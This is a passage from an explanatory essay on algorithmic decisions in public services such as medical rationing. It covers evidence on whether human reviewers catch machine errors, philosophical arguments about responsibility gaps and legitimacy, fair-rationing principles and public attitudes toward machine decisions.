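She could also use each country's ordinary complaints procedures and courts. The main difficulty, shown in the last column, is that her rights in Europe and Britain depend on facts about the doctor's work that she probably doesn't know. To show that the doctor's involvement meant little, she would need to know how long the review took or how often doctors at that hospital overrule the model.

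A patient with heart failure could also die before a reviewer finds that the refusal was wrong. The British articles set no deadline for a human review, although ministers can add one by regulation. A check before the refusal would therefore help her far more than a right to object afterwards.

A human signature can involve very little checking. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, after a computer had flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for routine procedures and does not deny anyone care, because it takes place after treatment.

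### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Legislators often assume that human overseers will catch an algorithm's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and compared the assumptions behind them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that requiring oversight can make things worse, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system and then blame the employee who failed to catch its errors.

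The largest body of evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) and occurred mainly in tasks that involved making decisions.

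Combining people with an AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when they were worse. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent. Together they reached 69 percent, so people overruled the AI too often when it was right.

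Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 decisions, corrects 60 percent of the machine's mistakes, and wrongly reverses 2 percent of its correct decisions.

| Machine's error rate | Mistakes before review | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes by the reviewer | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 580 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 196 | 276 |

The same reviewer clearly reduces mistakes in the first row but adds to them in the last. Review introduces more mistakes than it corrects when the machine's error rate falls below about 3.2 percent. As models improve, routine human checking could therefore increase the number of mistakes unless reviewers improve too.

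This is a serious argument against having people check everything, but counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. If reviewers could overturn only refusals, their mistakes would give some patients a pump they didn't need, which is usually less harmful than refusing one to a patient who did. That doesn't hold for livers, since giving one to the wrong patient takes it from another. The experiments also mostly measured average accuracy, but legislators who require a human check may worry more about rare disasters, such as a faulty update that refuses everyone over 60.

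### When professionals oversee a biased system

Many of these experiments used members of the public, who might be worse at checking than people with relevant training. The European Commission's research centre tested professionals instead. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,400 people in Italy and Germany who worked in human resources or banking. Each participant made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

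The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. They made less biased choices with the fair system, though their own prejudices still affected the results. Using a fair system reduced discrimination more than having a human oversee a discriminatory one. In later interviews, the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

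Automation bias affects doctors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
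| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. This is stronger evidence of bias among experts than the 2025 survey of earlier studies found. But we can't tell how many of the errors the suggestions caused without results for the same radiologists working alone.

Under the AI Act, overseers should be aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored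 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others.

Part of that gap reflects the loss of good advice, since the other group had correct advice on all six cases. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped. But wrong advice still misled the trained doctors, even though they had far more time for each case than a reviewer at an insurer might get.

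### Call screeners who overruled faulty scores

The best evidence in favour of human checking comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there take calls from the public about child abuse or neglect, and use a computer's estimate of the risk to each child to help decide which reports to investigate. The fault caused the computer to show them some wrong scores.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared the scores staff saw with the ones the tool should have shown. Staff had changed their decisions in line with the tool after its introduction, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

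The study covers only one agency, and it uses past cases instead of assigning wrong scores at random. Still, the staff were doing their ordinary jobs with real families, which makes the result more relevant to public services than many laboratory experiments. The staff had also spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could more easily notice a score that didn't fit the case. The bankers and recruiters in the European study had no comparable way to discover that their AI was biased.

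### Conditions for an effective check

Reviewers first need enough time to find a mistake. Reviewing 300,000 insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work for 70 doctors. An organisation that cannot afford this could review fewer cases but give each one enough time, starting with refusals that would be hard to reverse and cases close to the threshold. It would also need to review a random sample of the other cases, because the machine can be wrong even when a case is far from the threshold.

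Reviewers also need information that does not come from the machine. A reviewer who sees only a score and the data behind it can check the arithmetic but cannot discover that the data belong to someone else. In the imagined heart case, the doctor would have to examine the woman or speak to the specialist who recommended the pump. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, found that wrong AI advice did more damage when people saw it before forming their own judgement. Hospitals could have reviewers record a provisional decision before they open the model's recommendation. This takes longer, but disagreements would show which cases need a second look.

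Authority to refuse means little if refusing is much harder than agreeing. Telangana's officials had to justify rejecting the computer's result but not accepting it. An agency could require a short reason for either decision, or ask a second person to check a random sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the computer. The agency also has to examine the reasons people give for overriding, because unlimited freedom to override can be abused, as the bypassing of the American kidney list shows.

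Finally, the organisation needs a record of every override and what happened afterwards. A low override rate could mean that the machine is nearly always right or that reviewers have stopped looking. Managers can find out which by planting cases with known errors among the real ones. If reviewers catch only 20 of 100 planted errors, the low override rate is not good evidence that the machine is accurate. These tests must not affect real patients, and reviewers should know that some cases are tests, even if they can't tell which.

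Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve the plan. This would move some of the responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution that set the workload and bought the system.

A record of overrides can also expose a fault that no individual reviewer would recognise. A call screener in Allegheny County who disagreed with one score might have assumed the family was unusual. If the county had counted how often all its screeners disagreed with the tool, a sudden rise could have led it to check the software.

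## Who answers for the decision, and by what right it is made

Careful checking makes wrong decisions rarer, but some will get through, and the people they harm will want someone to answer for them. Some philosophers argue that when a machine has learned its own rules, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. Others object to using such a machine even if it never makes a mistake, because good results do not give the officials who use it a right to govern.

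### How blame can run out

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the way we usually divide blame between the maker and the user of a device. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Either way, we blame whoever had control. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

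1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict what it will do in a particular case, so they do not control that case.
4. If the machine then causes harm, it would be unjust to blame them, and nobody is responsible.

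One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in a tall building. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but not that the lift will come for the executive. The error is not a defect either, because the lift learns by trying things out.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets:

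1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot answer for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do, just as parents cannot answer for their grown-up children.
3. The commander who sends the weapon into battle does not control its choices either.
4. The weapon cannot answer for them, because holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and nobody can punish a machine that does not suffer.
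5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Matthias thinks law and morality will have to adapt to learning machines, because we cannot do without them. Sparrow, however, thinks armies must not use them, because killing people when nobody will answer for it treats those people like vermin. He writes only about war, but if a patient died after a machine ranked them too low for treatment, their relatives would also want to know who decided this and why.

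Sparrow doubts that human approval would solve the problem for long. Combat may become too fast for a person to approve each shot, and even a pilot who approves each one may rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, has the same problem, because an officer who listens to a voice for 20 seconds relies on the program for everything else.

Matthias's argument does not apply to the liver score, the kidney ranking or the tuna formula, because their rules stay fixed until people change them. In Telangana, secrecy and the number of officials involved were the main obstacles to finding someone to answer for a wrong decision. Finding that person would be harder with a system that kept changing its own rules.

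### A year of wrong rankings

Suppose a country uses a single learning system to rank everyone waiting for heart surgery, and the system updates itself every month. In January it starts treating few hospital visits as a sign of good health. People in remote villages visit hospitals less often because they live far away, so the system ranks them too low for a year. During that year, 140 of them die waiting instead of the usual 100.

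The most natural reply to Matthias is that the designers and the officials who commissioned the system are still responsible. They could not have predicted this particular mistake, but they knew a system that rewrites its own rules might go wrong, and they chose to use it. They also controlled how often anyone checked it. A monthly count of deaths among villagers would have shown about 12 instead of the usual 8, which could easily be chance. By the end of June, the total would have been about 70 instead of 50, which is much harder to dismiss as chance. If nobody added up the deaths, or if nobody acted on the total, officials are to blame for many of the later deaths.

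That leaves about 20 extra deaths in the first half of the year. But if officials had compared the rankings instead of waiting for deaths, they might have seen in January that villagers had suddenly dropped down the list. The gap in responsibility covers only the harm that reasonable checks would have missed, so better checks make it smaller.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, goes further and contends that his argument rests on an incoherent assumption. Critics can argue that if a machine really makes decisions, it should be able to answer for them, and if it does not, the decisions belong to the people who built and used it. Sparrow's best answer is his comparison with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to be responsible for what they do. The comparison shows that something can fall between a tool and a responsible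 adult, but it also suggests whom to blame, since an officer who sends children into battle is responsible for sending them.

Another reply is to assign responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever a military robot does. A health minister could do the same for the ranking system. The villagers' families would then know whom to question, and the minister would have a strong reason to insist on regular checks. If no minister would accept this responsibility, that would be a good reason not to use the system.

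Sparrow worries about punishing people for things they could not control. A minister's advance agreement to take responsibility only partly removes this unfairness, because it does not make her guilty of a mistake she had no way to discover. She may also have left office by the time the mistake is found. Advance agreement therefore works better for the duties to explain and compensate than for blame, because a government department can take on those duties permanently.

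Compensation is also difficult because nobody can tell which 40 of the 140 villagers would have lived. If each family had to prove that the system probably caused their relative's death, all of them would fail, because the chance in each case is only about 29 percent. The state could instead pay every family 29 percent of the full amount. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

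Some people reply that the gap is no worse than in any large bureaucracy. If 300 clerks had ranked the patients using a manual with the same mistake in it, each could have said they were following instructions. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that technological change has forced American government agencies to become more sophisticated since 1887, making them harder for courts and Congress to understand. The law responded by checking agencies' procedures instead of the substance of their decisions, and the procedures piled up without ensuring democratic control. It is also unclear who should answer for China's one-child limit, although no learning machine was involved.

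The comparison shows that machines did not create the problem, but that is a poor reason to add to it. Clerks and machines also differ in practice. A clerk who lived in one of the villages might have noticed that her neighbours kept dying and complained. But if the ministry has kept every version of the system, investigators can run each one on the same patients and find the month in which the mistake began, which they could not do with 300 clerks.

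### Why good results may not be enough

Suppose now that the system ranks every patient correctly. The officials who use it still need a right to do so. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for government organised around computer algorithms, which may or may not leave people some part in each decision. He thinks that legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others, depends on both results and procedures. A court that mistreated witnesses might reach more accurate verdicts, but it would not be legitimate. His argument has three steps:

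1. A legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is room, so books may end up beside kitchen appliances. This saves space and time, but workers can no longer find anything without the algorithm's help. They know its purpose and roughly how it works. Danaher thinks this understanding is not enough when a government has power over people, because those people must also be able to examine and criticise the factors that determine its decisions.

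The second step is true of some machines but not all. A patient can learn more about her ranking by changing her age in the liver calculator than she could have learned about a surgeon's private comparison of her with a dozen other people. The imagined heart system is a better example of what Danaher fears, because an explanation of it that was accurate in March might be wrong in April.

He is not confident that the usual remedies would work. Human reviewers would need specialist knowledge, so citizens would exchange rule by algorithms for rule by experts. He also considers giving everyone an AI assistant to help them understand the algorithms that affect them. Chatbots have made such assistants far more practical, but his objection still applies, because people would depend on the companies that built them.

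Danaher thinks algorithms have real benefits, which a society must weigh against the loss of participation and understanding. He does not conclude that governments should stop using algorithms.

### What officials have to explain

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates three questions about power: what someone uses it for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to hold it. A wise and kind dictator might use power for good ends, but his subjects would still have good reason to overthrow him. Likewise, being good at ranking patients does not give anyone the authority to do it.

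For Lazar, that authority has to come from the people, through democratic institutions. He compares authorising a government to giving consent, since both must be informed, public and revocable. He imagines a town that secretly uses a computer to choose 100 residents at random to fine people for littering, and keeps no record of the choice. If one of these residents tells you to pick up some litter, she cannot show that the town appointed her, so you have no reason to obey.

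Lazar concludes that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials are using their power properly. To do this, citizens need to know which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a tiny change in the data would reverse its decision, and who was responsible for setting it up. They do not need an account of every number inside a neural network.

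He gives the example of Robodebt, an automated system that sent Australians thousands of demands to repay benefits. A lawsuit revealed that it averaged people's income, which was unlawful. Suppose a man earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when he claimed benefits. Averaging his income over 26 fortnights makes it look as if he earned 1,000 dollars in every one, including those when he had no work. People can see what is wrong with this without technical training, but only if they know the rule.

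Lazar thinks officials owe such explanations mainly to the whole political community, not just to the person affected. If the heart system ranks a woman correctly but nobody with authority approved it, she may have no complaint about her place on the list, but her fellow citizens do, because someone else made a decision that was theirs to make or delegate.

Some philosophers object that a government can be legitimate even if ordinary people cannot tell that it is. Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most of us would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that we accept the drug because trials have tested it, we trust our doctors, and our doctors want what we want. The last reason does not apply to rationing, because a patient's own doctor wants her to recover, but a ranking system has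 to put some patients behind others. Those patients have more reason to ask why.

### Fair rationing without agreed principles

People who disagree about whether need or benefit should come first may still agree on how to decide. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains that the philosopher Norman Daniels and the doctor James Sabin based their approach to rationing, "accountability for reasonableness", on this idea. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out their four conditions, and the last column of the table applies them to the imagined heart system.

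| Condition | What it requires | What it would mean for the heart system |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant | The ministry can rank patients by how much surgery would help them, but not by hospital visits unless these really show who needs it |
| Publicity | Decisions and reasons that everyone can see | The ministry publishes the factors and every change to them |
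| Appeal | A way to challenge decisions and have them revised | A villager can submit new medical evidence, and a group of villagers can challenge the use of hospital visits |
| Enforcement | Regulation that makes sure the other conditions are met | An outside body can inspect the system and suspend it |

Publicity would be difficult with a system that updates itself every month, because the public would have 12 different rules to examine each year. The ministry could let the system keep learning but change the official ranking only once a year, after a public review. The ranking might be slightly less accurate between reviews, but a mistake like the one about hospital visits would be easier to catch before it affected anyone.

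The conditions do not guarantee a good rule. Fair-minded people could accept both need and benefit as relevant, but ranking patients by need would save different people than ranking them by benefit. Nunes and Rego (2013), in *Priority Setting in Health Care*, ask whether the approach is fair as well as legitimate, and propose giving priority to treatments that protect people's opportunities in life. *Who decides who goes first?* points out that the choice of decision-maker can make a fair process more or less likely. For example, a ministry that wrote the ranking rule and also heard the appeals would be judging its own work.

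### The case for the machine

The strongest argument for delegation is that people often fail these tests too. People asked to choose between the same kidney patients sometimes disagreed, so a patient's chances could depend on who was deciding. Seattle's dialysis committee reportedly favoured men with families. When American organisations bypassed the kidney waiting list, the kidneys went more often to patients with private insurance. A doctor may favour a colleague's relative without realising it, and will then record a medical reason for the choice.

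A published rule removes much of this uncertainty. An auditor can take 10,000 patient records, change only the home address from a village to a city, and count how many rankings change. The same test is less reliable with a doctor, who might remember the patients from the first review. A fault in a rule is also easier to correct than the habits of hundreds of doctors.

Danaher adds that algorithms already predict better than human experts in some fields. He discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that limiting human discretion can protect minorities from unconscious bias. Zarsky suggests that some of the unease about algorithms may come from a privileged majority who expect human officials to favour them. Danaher does not fully accept this, because programmers can build their biases into a system, but he thinks careful designers could remove some of them.

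In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq found no general justification for such a right, either in greater accuracy or in people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons. He proposed a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead. In statistics, a forecast is well calibrated if, of every 100 patients given a 10 percent risk of dying, about ten die. The villagers could show that the heart system failed this test for them, without having to prove that doctors would have done better.

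These arguments support rules that outsiders can test and officials can correct, but they do little to justify secret software like Telangana's. They also leave out one benefit of human inconsistency. If one hospital refuses a patient, she can ask another, whereas under a national ranking the second hospital would give her the same answer. Such a system therefore needs a better appeals process than the doctors it replaces did.

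### What the public thinks

Many people object to machines making moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports experiments about driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred that people make the moral decisions, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They objected even when the machine's decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to advice made it more acceptable, but the aversion was hard to remove.

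People may be slower to condemn a machine than a person. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Bigman, Gray and three colleagues studied hiring that discriminated by sex. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and less inclined to blame the company. If this also holds for public services, an official who expects a decision to be unpopular has a reason to leave it to a machine.

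Most of these participants were judging imaginary cases, and patients who had waited years under a system they thought corrupt might prefer a machine. Aversion still matters for legitimacy, because a government that needs its citizens' authorisation cannot assume they have given it. But aversion does not show that a machine decides badly.

### Who could consent to decisions about births

Most of the people a population target would affect do not exist yet, so they cannot vote, complain or join a campaign, as a patient waiting for surgery can. The target also helps determine which of them will be born.

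No one consents to being born, and we do not think parents wrong their children by failing to ask. The lack of consent from future people therefore does not rule out making decisions that affect them, and it is no special objection to a machine or a government doing so. A population rule differs from a parent's choice because it also controls people outside the family who are alive and could refuse.

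Voters can authorise some policies, such as paying for childcare, which doesn't force any woman to have a child. Their agreement provides much less justification for a limit on births, because a majority that includes many people who are too old to have children, or who want none, could impose the limit on women who do want them. A vote could not have made China's forced abortions acceptable. Lazar's requirements for legitimate power include keeping it to the minimum needed for a justified aim.

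Lazar's comparison with consent raises two further problems for a limit on births. People must know what they are consenting to, but a limit can look successful for decades before the population ages. They must also be able to change their minds, but repeal may come too late for women who wanted a child while the limit was in force.

A legislature could make a birth policy expire unless elected representatives renewed it. If the policy lasted 18 years, the first people born under it would reach voting age just as it came up for renewal, but that would be far too long for the women living under it to wait.
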